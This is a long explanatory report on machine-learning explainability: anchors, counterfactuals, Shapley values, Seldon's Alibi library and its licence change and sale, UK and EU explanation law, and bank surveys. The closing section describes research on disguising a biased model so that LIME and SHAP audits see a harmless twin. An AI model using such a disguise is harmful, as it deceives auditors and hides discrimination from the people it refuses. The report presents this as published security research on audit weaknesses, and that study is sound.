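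Ribeiro and colleagues tested how well 26 students who knew some machine learning could use anchors to predict a model's behaviour. The students saw one or two explanations, then predicted the model's decisions on new cases or answered "I don't know". The researchers compared anchors with LIME, their earlier method, which approximates the model around one case with a weighted sum. On income data, students who had seen one anchor made a prediction in 43% of cases and were always right. Those who had seen one LIME explanation made a prediction in 89% of cases, and 68% of those predictions were right. Students also took less than half as long with anchors.

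So anchors seem to stop people from overreaching, at least at first. But after a second explanation on the same data, precision with anchors fell to 87%, slightly below LIME's 90%. With the data on prisoners, precision was about 98% after a single explanation of either kind. Loan applicants and complaints staff might also do worse than machine learning students.

### Beside a live model

A data scientist can run Alibi on a laptop, but Seldon wanted customers to use it with live models. In Seldon Core, its system for running models on a company's servers, the explainer is a separate service beside the model. When someone requests an explanation, the explainer receives the application, makes altered copies, sends them to the model as ordinary prediction requests, and builds a rule from the results. The model needs no changes, and the explainer doesn't need access to its internals.

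The explainer returns the rule, its precision and coverage, and the settings used to generate it. Klaise and colleagues present this record as an audit trail. If a customer complains a year later, the lender can show which method and threshold produced the reason it gave.

Finding an anchor takes time and computing power, because it can require thousands of predictions. The explanations in the original anchors paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes, so a lender would probably produce them on request rather than with every decision. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by storing old rules and adapting them to new cases. The reinforcement-learning method for counterfactuals avoids the delay by training a second model in advance to produce them on demand.

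Seldon's paid platform offers far fewer explanation methods than the library. Seldon's *Model Explanations* lists only anchors for tables, anchors for images and Kernel SHAP for tables. An older version also included anchors for text. A lender would need to set up a custom explainer to get counterfactuals on the platform.

Alibi Detect, a sister library, addresses whether the model should be making the prediction at all. It flags outliers, which are single strange cases such as an applicant aged 19 with an income of £4 million, and drift, which is a change in the data as a whole.

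A simple drift test compares recent applications with the training data. A quarter of past applicants earned £25,000 or less, so among 400 new ones the lender would expect about 100. If 140 earn that little, the count is 4.6 standard deviations above the expected number, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. This result shows that the model is now working on a different population, but it doesn't prove that the model has got worse. It should also make the staff distrust their anchors, because the 96.2% and the 8% both came from the old data.

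Monitoring the inputs would not have caught the problem with the careless branch manager. After he left, the applications could have looked the same even though the branch no longer predicted default. To detect this kind of change, called concept drift, the lender needs to know which new loans were repaid, which may take years.

### How much a 95% rule guarantees

An anchor's precision holds only for the perturbation distribution. Suppose the model approves people with low incomes and large debts if they have lived at the same address for 20 years, and 3.8% of the rows in the dataset meet that condition. That exception alone would account for the 96.2% precision. In a town where 15% of applicants have lived at one address that long, the same anchor for the same model would have a precision of only 85%.

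*Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, a 2022 paper, measured how large such gaps can be. It tested anchors on decision trees, which are simple enough that a rule's precision can be calculated exactly over every possible input. For a tree that predicted incomes, anchors had an average precision of 76.8% when built from copies drawn from the dataset and 93.7% when built from copies drawn uniformly from all possible values. For a tree that diagnosed skin diseases, the figures were 33% and 87%.

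These numbers are worse than a lender would see, because the exact count gives equal weight to every combination of values, including ones no applicant will ever have. But on a dataset of image textures, precision was about 32% with both kinds of sampling, so the choice of distribution isn't the whole explanation. The paper's own method, which uses the exact count to choose the variables, reached over 98% precision on the income data with about six conditions, though it works only for decision trees.

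In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) examined whether anchors have any exceptions. They translated tree ensembles into logical formulas and used a solver to search for an input that satisfied the anchor but got a different prediction.

| Dataset | Anchors with at least one exception |
|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.0% |
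| Incomes | 80.5% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 84.4% |
| Rearrest after prison | 99.4% |
| German credit | 99.7% |

A model had classified a pit viper as a reptile, and the anchor was that it had no hair, milk, teeth or fins. One exception was a real animal in the same dataset, a toad, which fits that rule but which the model correctly classified as an amphibian.

A rule meant to hold 95% of the time can have exceptions and still meet that standard, so 99.7% is not a failure rate. But *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) defends the strict test by quoting the original description of an anchor, as a rule under which changes to the other values "do not matter". A customer who reads "IF income ≤ £25,000 AND debts > £12,000 THEN refuse" will probably also assume that nothing else matters, because the rule does not include the word "usually".

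Ignatiev and colleagues could also repair the anchors. Their program started with all of a case's values, which together guarantee the prediction, and dropped each one that the solver showed to be unnecessary. It tried dropping the values outside the anchor first, to keep more of the original rule, but the pit viper's repaired rule still lost two of its four conditions and gained four others. Rules for Lending Club loans grew only from 1.3 conditions to 1.4 on average, while rules for German credit grew from 2.2 to 9.0. The longer rules are accurate but long for a letter. The repair also needs the full model in a form that a solver can handle, so it loses the main convenience of anchors.

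For images, the copies are the weak point. The original method pastes part of another picture over whatever the rule leaves out, and Ribeiro and colleagues admitted that the results were unrealistic. *GANchors* (2019) uses a generative model to fill the gaps more plausibly. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) points out that the official anchors code for text also makes its copies differently from the published method.

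### Different answers to the same question

Anchors rely on random samples, so running the method twice on the same prediction can give two different rules. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) reports an average of seven different rules for the same person in the COMPAS data, with the inputs unchanged. When the inputs varied very slightly, anchors gave between about seven and 14 rules per person across three datasets, while the paper's own, more stable method gave between 1.1 and 1.5. Some of these rules may differ by only one minor condition, but an applicant who asks twice could still get two different reasons. A lender can get the same rule every time by fixing the random seed, but this hides the problem, because a different seed could give a different rule.

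Two anchors can also contradict each other, with one implying approval and the other refusal for the same applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this possible but unlikely. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated their experiments with four types of model on three datasets and found conflicts in all 12 combinations. For Lending Club loans, between 1.1% and 9.4% of pairs of rules with opposite predictions could apply to the same input. The paper checked only whether such an input could exist, so real applicants may fall into the overlap less often.

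Counterfactuals disagree more openly, since there are usually many ways to cross from one decision to another. Seldon ran its four methods on one wine that a model had rated good, asking each for a similar wine that the model would rate bad:

| | Original | Basic | Contrastive | Prototype-guided | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol (%) | 10.5 | 9.88 | 9.65 | 9.94 | 9.83 |
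| Sulphates | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Residual sugar | 1.6 | 1.58 | 1.48 | 1.6 | 2.19 |
| Free sulphur dioxide | 5.0 | 4.96 | 2.71 | 5.0 | 6.33 |

All four methods lower the alcohol and the sulphates, which is some evidence that those variables matter to the model. Two methods lower the sugar, one leaves it unchanged and one raises it by more than a third. All four results are valid, because the model rates each altered wine as bad. But if the model were judging loan applications, the choice of method would determine what the lender told the applicant to do.

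Comparing different kinds of explanation is harder still. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) combines several methods into one ranking of the variables. To include anchors, it turns each rule into scores, giving each variable 1 minus the share of the data that meets its condition. In the loan example, a quarter of applicants meet each of the income and debt conditions, so both variables score 0.75. The Shapley values for the same applicant were 25 points for income and 15 for debts. Averaging the two would mix information about the model with the effect of where Alibi put its quartiles, even though the result would look more conclusive than either.

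### Advice that nobody can follow

The formula for the basic counterfactual does not require x′ to be realistic. The method may produce a 24-year-old applicant who has lived at her address for 30 years, if that is the nearest point the model would approve. Seldon warns that the basic method is unlikely to give results that make sense to people.

The contrastive and prototype-guided methods add an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct typical data. It reconstructs unusual inputs badly, so the software can penalise any counterfactual with a large reconstruction error. The prototype-guided method also pulls the search towards typical members of the target class, such as approved borrowers. These prototypes summarise real data, unlike Leap's synthetic images. In the wine example, the prototype-guided method changed only two variables, fewer than any other method.

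A realistic counterfactual can still be useless. Many people are two years younger than the applicant, but telling her to be two years younger "isn't very helpful", as Seldon notes. The reinforcement-learning method lets the lender set constraints, for example that age can't fall and place of birth can't change. These prevent impossible advice, provided nobody has missed a constraint. But the counterfactual shows only how the model would respond to a different application, not whether this applicant could earn another £10,500 or whether paying off her debts would make her more likely to repay.

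### Large language models

Seldon built Alibi mainly for models that classify cases or predict a number, whereas a large language model (LLM) writes text. In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain one property of a complex output, such as whether a translation contained a particular word, but they left explaining a whole output to future work.

Anchors can therefore still be useful if the lender asks the LLM a narrower question. If an LLM reads an applicant's letter and answers only "approve" or "refuse", it is a classifier, and the software can look for words in the letter that keep the answer the same when other words change. This can reveal crude shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a system that answered questions about a photograph of a dog, and found that the anchor for one answer was the word "What". The system still answered "dog" when asked "What toenail is paired in this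 flowchart?"

The number of LLM calls needed is a serious obstacle. A letter of 1,000 words has 1,000 possible one-word rules, and if the search keeps ten of them, the next round has nearly 10,000 candidates. With ten copies for each candidate, that round alone would need about 100,000 calls. Leap's PIZZA saved calls by testing large chunks of a prompt first, but it only scored the tokens and didn't look for a rule.

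The copies also have to read like real letters. Alibi generates them with BERT, RoBERTa or DistilBERT, language models from 2018 and 2019 that are far weaker than the systems a lender would now want to explain. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) extends a text anchor with the fewest extra words needed to guarantee the prediction for a defined set of altered texts. But this method requires access to the network itself, which the owners of closed LLMs don't provide.

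The rest of the library offers even less. None of its counterfactual methods handles text. Integrated gradients does, but Seldon still lists it as supporting only TensorFlow, although most open-weight LLMs run on PyTorch, a rival framework. In 2021, Klaise and colleagues named equal support for PyTorch as a key goal.

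## Why did Seldon stop licensing Alibi as open source?

Seldon wanted companies that used Alibi on live models to pay for it. The old licence, Apache 2.0, let anyone use the code for almost any purpose, including in products they sold. On 22 January 2024 Seldon moved all future releases of Alibi Explain, Alibi Detect and Seldon Core to the Business Source License (BSL), which lets anyone read the code but restricts its use in production.

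### A company built on running models

Before founding Seldon in 2014, Housley led a startup that recommended news stories to millions of readers. That work taught him how hard it is to get models running at scale, according to The Alan Turing Institute. In 2015, Seldon joined a Barclays and Techstars programme for startups.

Wikipedia's *Seldon (company)* lists three funding rounds. Amadeus Capital Partners led the first, of €3 million, in 2019. AlbionVC and Cambridge Innovation Capital led a £7.1 million round in November 2020, and Bright Pixel later led a $20 million round. At the exchange rates of the time, the sum of these rounds is consistent with the total of about $33 million that SiliconANGLE reported.

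Most of Seldon's business was in running models with Seldon Core, which can also test a new version of a model on part of the traffic. Its customers included PayPal, Experian, Audi and Johnson & Johnson. Bajaj, the chief executive of TrueFoundry, also names Best Buy and Verizon.

Seldon called its business model "open core". It gave away Core and Alibi, and charged for support and for a larger platform with features such as auditing. Explainability was an extra for models that were already running. Seldon's job advertisement for a *Lead Solutions Architect (AI/ML Customer Success)* lists explainability last among the things the platform handles, after running models, managing LLMs and monitoring.

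### The chief executive's reasons

Seldon (2024) argued in its announcement that the value of Core and Alibi was "no longer commensurate with the licensing and pricing model". The company also wanted to gain more control over how people made money from the projects and "reduce the threat of others benefitting from our efforts". Plushcap's *The Future of Seldon* names James Perry, the chief executive, as the author of the announcement.

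Perry didn't say who the others were. He may have meant consultancies, which under Apache 2.0 could build Alibi into a paid service and owe Seldon nothing, but he may also have meant ordinary companies that used the software without paying. Seldon counted more than 10 million deployed models, the vast majority of them on its free software. Its turnover for the financial year that ended two months later was only about £1.6 million.

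Seldon also got little free labour in return. By around 2023, Alibi Explain had 581 commits, or saved changes, according to Ecosyste.ms' *alibi*. Seldon's own team and an automatic updating program made all but about a dozen of them. The outsiders contributed their work under Apache 2.0, which allows Seldon to include it in a larger project under the BSL. Seldon lists 14 such commits for Alibi Detect.

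In the announcement, Seldon presented the change as a "re-commitment to our open core principles", because MLServer, a basic program for running models, would stay under Apache 2.0. But MLServer doesn't explain predictions, so the open part of the business no longer included new releases of the explanation software. Seldon's *Licensing FAQs* says the company now describes Core and Alibi as "Free & Open" instead of open source. The licence, which Seldon reproduces for Core 1 in *License*, states that it is "not an Open Source license".

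### What the licence allows

Anyone may copy, change and redistribute the code, as long as the changed version stays under the BSL. Whether they can use it for free depends mainly on whether the model they use it on is in production, which Seldon defines as any stage other than development, testing or staging (the final checks before launch).

| Use of Alibi Explain 0.9.5 or later | Terms |
|---|---|
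| A lender tests a new loan model before launch | Free |
| The lender explains refusals by its live model | Paid licence |
| A non-profit university explains its own live model | Free |
| A software firm sells a product that contains Alibi | Separate agreement with Seldon |

The lender's data scientists could therefore use Alibi without paying to find out whether a new model relied on the branch code. Once the lender was using the model to decide real applications, they would need a licence to use Alibi to give an applicant a reason, and apparently even to study the live model on a laptop.

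The exception for education covers only non-profit educational institutions that don't sell the software or anything that includes it. A charity or hospital that wasn't an educational institution would have to pay, as a bank would. Seldon has advertised a production licence for the two Alibi libraries together at £15,000, or $18,000, a year.

The restrictions on each version end four years after its release, when that version moves to Apache 2.0. Seldon released Alibi Explain 0.9.5, the first version under the BSL, on the day of the announcement, so it becomes open source on 22 January 2028. Version 0.9.6 follows on 18 April 2028. *Moving Away From Open Source* (2024), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, explains that the BSL requires this move within four years, so Seldon chose the longest period allowed.

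The change also applied only to future releases. Version 0.9.4, from July 2023, is still under Apache 2.0, so the lender can keep using it with live models for free. Seldon's FAQ includes a question about what happens to people who had the software under the old licence, but the answer is still placeholder text ("Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet").

### What a paying customer got

The free version was a serious competitor to the paid one because it had all the same explanation methods. Seldon added the last new methods in version 0.9.0, in January 2023, according to its *Releases* (2024). Version 0.9.5 fixed bugs and kept Alibi working with newer versions of other Python packages. Version 0.9.6 mainly removed Alibi's need for a package called Pydantic.

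That sort of maintenance is useful to a bank, since a library that nobody updates eventually stops working with the software around it. But Seldon didn't keep it up, so the paid version is ageing too. On 23 November 2026, Seldon's latest version on PyPI, the main directory of Python packages, was still 0.9.6. Its optional SHAP methods rely on Numba, a package that speeds up Python code, and that release accepts only versions of Numba below 0.60.

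The slowdown began before the licence change. Seldon put out eight releases of Alibi Explain between March 2022 and July 2023, then none for six months. It had already taken down the library's public roadmap in January 2023 because the page was out of date. After the change, Seldon put out the two small releases, then nothing for more than two and a half years. So the new licence can't have started the decline, but charging for Alibi didn't reverse it. Core got more attention, at least at first. Seldon's *Releases* (2024) dates version 2.8.1 of Core 2 to March 2024, two months after Seldon named 2.7 as the first version under the BSL.

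Since then, bots have done much of the remaining work on Alibi Explain. Ecosyste.ms counted 30 proposed code changes in a year ending around mid-2025. Bots submitted 22 of them, mostly to update the packages that Alibi depends on, and Seldon had accepted only seven of the 30.

### Did the users leave?

There are no download figures from before the licence change to compare with later ones. Ecosyste.ms recorded 13,482 downloads from PyPI in one month around September 2025, so Alibi hadn't been abandoned. But companies' automated systems download the same package repeatedly, and the figure doesn't separate paying users from free ones or new versions from old.

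The number of people who had starred Alibi Explain on GitHub, where Seldon publishes the code, rose from 2,402 in October 2024 to 2,648 in May 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms and SourcePulse's *alibi by SeldonIO*. But a star is only a bookmark, and few people remove one when they stop using a project. Forks, which are separate copies that other people can develop, rose from 253 to 260 in the first 11 months of that period. There was no rush to copy the code, but this doesn't rule out a large group of users starting their own version, which would need only one fork.

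Many users had free alternatives to Alibi. A lender that wanted only Shapley values had little reason to pay for Alibi, because its SHAP methods run the free SHAP package. Captum, a free library for PyTorch models, offers integrated gradients, which Alibi supports only for TensorFlow. Anyone who wanted anchors could keep using version 0.9.4 or use the original researchers' code. How many users switched is unknown.

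### Shrinking, then sold

Seldon's accounts for the year to 31 March 2025 were the first to cover a full year under the new licence. The table uses figures from Endole's *Seldon Technologies Limited*, which gives the 2025 amounts and the changes from the year before.

| | March 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover for the year | £1.62 million | £1.87 million |
| Employees | 54 | 31 |
| Cash | £5.02 million | £1.58 million |
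| Net assets | £6.27 million | £2.65 million |

Seldon's sales grew by 16%, but it was still spending far more than it earned. If its cash had kept falling at the same rate, it would have run out in less than six months, though a smaller staff would have slowed the fall. Seldon also issued new shares four times between December 2024 and September 2025, perhaps to raise money.

TrueFoundry didn't disclose what it paid for Seldon in June 2026. A month later Bajaj described the purchase as "Seldon's business and customers", which could mean that TrueFoundry didn't buy the company itself. SiliconANGLE, however, reported that TrueFoundry had acquired Seldon Technologies Ltd. This matters to anyone who wants a licence, because Seldon Technologies grants the licences and it is unclear from either description who now owns the code. Seldon Technologies was still active on the company register in October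 2025, and its accounts to March 2026 are due by the end of December.

Seldon's customers are to move to TrueFoundry's platform, with support for their existing systems in the meantime. TrueFoundry's press release about the purchase didn't mention explainability and was mostly about giving Seldon's customers a way to run AI agents. In a technical post, TrueFoundry did list Alibi among the things Seldon brings, and said that model explanations will feed into its platform. It also said that companies have mostly finished building their predictive models and are putting new money into LLMs and agents. TrueFoundry has an interest in saying this, because it sells tools for agents. If it is right, Alibi is in the wrong part of the market, because its methods mostly explain predictive models.

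### Worth charging for, or too expensive to give away?

Perry's announcement supports the flattering explanation that customers valued Alibi enough to pay for it. Seldon sold Alibi under a separate licence from Core, so it must have expected some buyers. Seldon's turnover also rose the following year.

That rise is weak evidence, however. It came to £255,000, equivalent to 17 Alibi licences at the advertised price. Alibi almost certainly didn't account for all of it, because companies also had to start paying for new versions of Core, which was more widely used. Seldon's net assets fell by £3.62 million in the same year. Covering that with Alibi alone would have taken about 240 more licences, which would have been hard to sell when the previous version was free and had the same methods.

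The release history fits better with the explanation that Seldon could no longer afford to develop Alibi for free. Seldon was paying for nearly all the work, and it had stopped adding methods a year before it started charging. It didn't resume development afterwards, which suggests that licences didn't sell well. But Seldon was cutting its staff by 43%, and might have neglected even a profitable library to keep its main product going.

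Both explanations may also overstate Alibi's importance. Seldon changed Core's licence on the same day and gave the same reasons, so it may have applied one decision to everything above its entry-level product.

The public accounts don't divide turnover by product. Even the number of Alibi licences sold wouldn't show how much customers would pay for explanations, because every licence included Alibi Detect, and a bank might have bought one just to get warnings when its data changed.

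## What do companies want when they pay for explainability?

Seldon's accounts don't show how much its customers cared about explanations. The law gives British lenders some reason to care, but they could meet most of their legal duties without buying explanation software.

### What the law requires

Until 5 February 2026, UK data protection law banned organisations from making significant decisions about people entirely by machine, with narrow exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that ban with an approach that Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes as more permissive and based on safeguards. According to the legal directory Chambers, the remaining restriction covers significant decisions based entirely or partly on special category data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. A model that uses income, debts and time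 at an address therefore falls outside it.

A lender that lets a model refuse an application must still tell the applicant about the decision and let her give her side, ask for a person to step in, and contest the result. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars* reports that the ICO welcomed these safeguards as stronger than the old ones. If the applicant asks, the lender must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". A letter saying that her debts were too high for her income might be enough if it was true, and explainability software is meant to help the lender check that.

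Companies also need someone to reply when people write back to complain. The ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) gave 19 June 2026 as the date when organisations would need a complaints procedure.

The 2020 guidance from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute is more detailed than the law but not binding. It describes six kinds of explanation: the reasons for the decision, who is responsible for it, what data went into it, and what the organisation did about fairness, about safety and performance, and about the system's wider impact. Only explaining the reasons calls for something like feature attribution. A lender could write most of the rest from its own records and test results. The ICO is also updating its separate guidance on automated decisions, and opened a consultation on a draft on 31 March 2026.

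Banks must also satisfy financial regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, expects large banks to validate their models, monitor them and understand their limits. Banks and insurers told the PRA in late 2025 that they saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). But explainability came up when the PRA met chief risk officers to discuss its model risk principles. It is also on the agenda of the AI Consortium, a group of firms and officials that the Bank of England described in an April 2026 letter, so the regulators don't seem to consider the matter settled.

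The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers, expects firms to communicate in ways customers can understand. The FCA's *AI in financial services*, published in October 2026, gives examples of good and poor practice.

A British lender with customers in the European Union may also have to follow the EU's AI Act. When a high-risk AI system plays a part in a decision that seriously affects someone, Article 86 gives that person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. This includes loan decisions, because the Act counts systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, according to the leasing trade body Leaseurope.

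The start date of this right is less clear. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the EU did not postpone Article 86. But the rules for classifying and controlling high-risk systems such as credit scoring will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). As the law is written, a refused applicant has therefore had the right since August 2026. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, and a court might agree.

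An older EU right may be more useful to her for now. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had turned down after an automated credit check. The court held that sending the customer a complex formula didn't count as an explanation, but suggested it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The ruling doesn't bind British courts, though they can take it into account.

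None of these rules requires a lender to study its model's weights. It could comply by using black-box methods or a model simple enough to read. The AI Act comes closest to requiring access to model internals, because it lets the authorities demand a high-risk system's source code when ordinary tests and audits are not enough. But that power belongs to the authorities, and a network's source code reveals little about what the network has learned.

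### What financial firms told the regulators

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is its fourth survey with the FCA. It came out on 26 October, and 105 of the 196 participating firms completed the full version, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The table compares it with the third survey, the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), using further figures from Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). A high-materiality system is one that its owner thinks has a large effect on the business or its customers.

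| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that took part | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems from third parties | 33% | 39% |
| High-materiality systems from third parties | 35% | 53% |
| AI systems rated high-materiality | 16% | 7% |

The regulators warned that the two years are not directly comparable, because the respondents and the scope of the survey changed.

In 2024, 81% of the firms using AI used some explanation method, and more than half used at least three. General rankings of the input variables were the most common, at 72%, followed by Shapley values, at 64%. So explainability was already normal in British finance, and free software could provide much of it. But a bank that had once run SHAP on a fraud model would count the same as one that explained every refused loan. The percentages also don't show who read the explanations or whether they changed any decisions.

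Firms had explainability methods but were often unsure that they understood their AI. In the same survey, 46% reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, while 34% reported a complete one. The Bank of England attributed the partial understanding largely to models bought from outside. The 2026 survey used a different question but found a similar problem. Among its respondents, 77% reported deep knowledge of the systems they had built themselves, but only 24% reported it for third-party systems.

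A black-box method should help here, but the bank would have to send the supplier's model thousands of altered applications, which the supplier might charge for or forbid. Wraight reports that 81% of firms relied instead on assurances and contracts from their suppliers. 54% had difficulty applying model risk principles to models from outside, and 34% named limited transparency as a major constraint on using third-party AI. These firms would like to know more about the models they have bought, but they might not pay a third company to explain them when they could press the supplier to do it as a condition of the contract.

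The type of AI in use is changing too. In 2024 the most common models were gradient-boosted trees, which made up 32% of uses and suit Shapley values well. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17%. By 2026 generative AI accounted for 56% of reported systems. This supports TrueFoundry's claim that the new money is going into language models and agents, although the number of systems is a poor measure of spending.

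Language models do not seem to have taken over lending decisions, however. DIGIT reports that 80% of the firms in the full survey had deployed AI agents, mostly to support people's decisions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. At most 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as approving customer outcomes or making payments. The lender in the earlier examples, which uses a model of income and debts, is probably still typical.

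Some executives are also open to trading transparency for performance. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) describes a survey of 300 banking executives in 31 countries, which FT Longitude carried out in June and July. In the survey, 63% said they would consider a less transparent system if it performed better, and only 18% said their bank had fully working governance for its AI models. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI to banks, sponsored the research, and "would consider" is a weak commitment. Still, executives who thought the law demanded full transparency would have been less likely to give that answer.

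### Who reads the explanations

In the best-known study of how organisations use explanations, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. They found that most of the explanations in use went to machine learning engineers debugging their own models, and that few reached the people the models were used to assess.

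It makes commercial sense for companies to give explanations to their engineers rather than to loan applicants. An engineer who finds that a loan model relies on the branch code can fix it before the company loses money, and can judge whether an odd explanation comes from a fault in the model or in the explanation method. An applicant can do neither, and a wrong explanation sent to her could become evidence in a complaint. But engineers are hard to sell explanations to, because they can install a free library themselves, and even Seldon's restrictive licence allowed free testing.

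In hospitals, clinicians might act on a model's output, and they have their own ideas about what an explanation should contain. *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with four nurses and three resident doctors from intensive care at a large teaching hospital in Bristol. The interviews used two invented patients and covered decisions such as when someone is well enough to move to an ordinary ward.

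The clinicians wanted information rather than instructions. One doctor was "really uncomfortable being recommended an action by the system" and preferred to see the data and decide. Another would distrust software that repeatedly flagged patients as ready to leave, but would take more notice if it listed the factors in favour. They wanted a short summary, with more detail a click away, inside the software they already used. One suggested highlighting the organ systems that were preventing a patient from leaving, such as the brain or the heart, because doctors already think in those terms.

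A list of Shapley values could supply some of this. It would be better grouped by organ than ranked by size, and each value would need the patient's history beside it, since a blood pressure that is normal for one person is alarming for another. The clinicians also rely on information that isn't in the data, such as how the patient looks from the end of the bed and whether the ward has enough staff that weekend. An explanation can therefore be completely faithful to the model and still omit the reasons a nurse cares about most.

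They also saw a danger in good explanations. A doctor who is shown three options may stop looking for a fourth.

The study had seven participants, none of them consultants, and each group had about 35 minutes, so it shows only what some clinicians say they want. Nobody used a working tool. The journal *JMIR Human Factors* accepted a later version in October 2026, and its title, *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Transparent and Trustworthy Decision Support Systems*, no longer mentions explainable AI. The new title suits the findings, because most of the clinicians' requests were about presenting evidence well, and a hospital could meet many of them without any method for explaining a model.

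### Faculty, where explainability came with the consultants

Faculty, a London company founded in 2014, did original research on explanations but earned its money by building AI systems for clients and advising them. According to The Stack (2026), it sells AI tools, strategy, safety and design services, and its customers include the NHS, the Ministry of Defence and OpenAI. Faculty's clients could therefore get explanations as part of a larger job, whereas Seldon had to persuade customers to buy Alibi separately.

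Its researchers worked on two weaknesses of the Shapley value. One is that its average includes orders of adding the variables that make no causal sense. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley Values*, proposed weighting the orders:

φᵢ = Σ w(π) × [ v(variables before i in π, and i) − v(variables before i in π) ]

where the sum runs over all orders π and the weights w(π) add up to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. An analyst who knows that one variable causes another can instead give a weight of zero to every order that puts the effect before its cause.

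In the earlier example, income got 25 of the 40 points and debts got 15. If low income leads people into debt, only the order with income first counts, so income and debts get 20 each, even though the model and the applicant haven't changed.

The choice of order can be much more sensitive than that. Suppose a model uses only income, and women in the data earn less on average. The average risk is 30% overall and 36% for women, and one woman's income puts her at 50%.

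| Order | Sex adds | Income adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sex first | 6 | 14 |
| Income first | 0 | 20 |
| Average (ordinary Shapley value) | 3 | 17 |

If sex comes first in the order, the explanation attributes the effect of the pay gap to sex. If income comes first, income counts as a fair reason for the refusal, and the explanation attributes to sex only what income can't account for. Frye and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because an analyst can use the order to look for discrimination that no legitimate variable explains. But somebody at the lender or its consultancy has to decide which variables count as legitimate.

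The other weakness is that filling in missing values from unrelated people can create impossible applicants, for whom the model's predictions may be nonsense. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) offered two remedies. One trains a generative model to fill the gaps with realistic values. The other trains a network to estimate the predictions directly from incomplete records, which is more stable but less flexible.

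Using realistic values can give credit to variables that the model never uses, as it does to sex in the table. Sundararajan and Najmi had already pointed out this drawback with their diabetes data. Faculty's researchers saw it as an advantage, arguing that the usual method can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive attribute when the model gets at it through other variables. Both are right, and the better method depends on whether the customer wants to know what the model computes or whom its decisions affect.

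The consultancy Accenture completed its purchase of Faculty on 16 March 2026 and made Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, its own chief technology officer (Accenture, 2026). About 400 staff moved with him. Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK's Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the terms, though BusinessCloud (2026) puts the price at more than $1 billion. Accenture praised Faculty's record of "applying AI safely", but it was buying a large consultancy with government clients and a product called Frontier that combines business data. How much of the price was for explainability is unknown, and it may have been very little.

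### An explanation that hides the reason

A company that wants explanations only to satisfy an auditor does not need them to be true. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed how such a company could cheat. Sameer Singh, who had helped invent both LIME and anchors, worked on the paper.

Many of the altered copies that LIME and Kernel SHAP make of a record are unrealistic, so software can learn to recognise them. Slack and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real records from copies and built it into a dishonest model:

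e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) if x looks like a copy

Here *f* is the biased model that makes the real decisions and ψ is a harmless one meant for the auditor. Volkswagen used a similar trick in its emissions scandal, when its cars' software detected laboratory tests and reduced pollution until they ended.

The researchers tried the attack on COMPAS data about reoffending, crime figures for American communities and German credit records. The biased model based its decisions on race in the first two cases and on sex in the third. LIME ranked race as the most important variable in the undisguised COMPAS model. When the model was disguised, LIME gave the top rank to a meaningless variable that the researchers had added. SHAP was harder to fool, but the attack often worked on it too.

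A simple case shows why SHAP resists a little. Suppose a lender's model has ten input variables and refuses every woman. Its harmless twin refuses anyone who has spent less than five years at their address. Half the applicants are women, half have short stays, and the variables are unrelated to one another. If the detector catches every copy, the Shapley values for two refused women, in percentage points, are:

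| Applicant and model | Address | Sex | Each of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either woman, no disguise | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Two years at her address, disguised | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Twenty years at her address, disguised | −40 | 10 | 10 |

The deception works perfectly for the woman with the short stay, because the harmless model would have refused her too. But it would have approved the other woman, and since Shapley values have to add up to the real prediction, the difference of 100 points is spread evenly over all ten variables. An auditor might wonder why nine of them each count for exactly ten points, but wouldn't learn that sex was the real reason.

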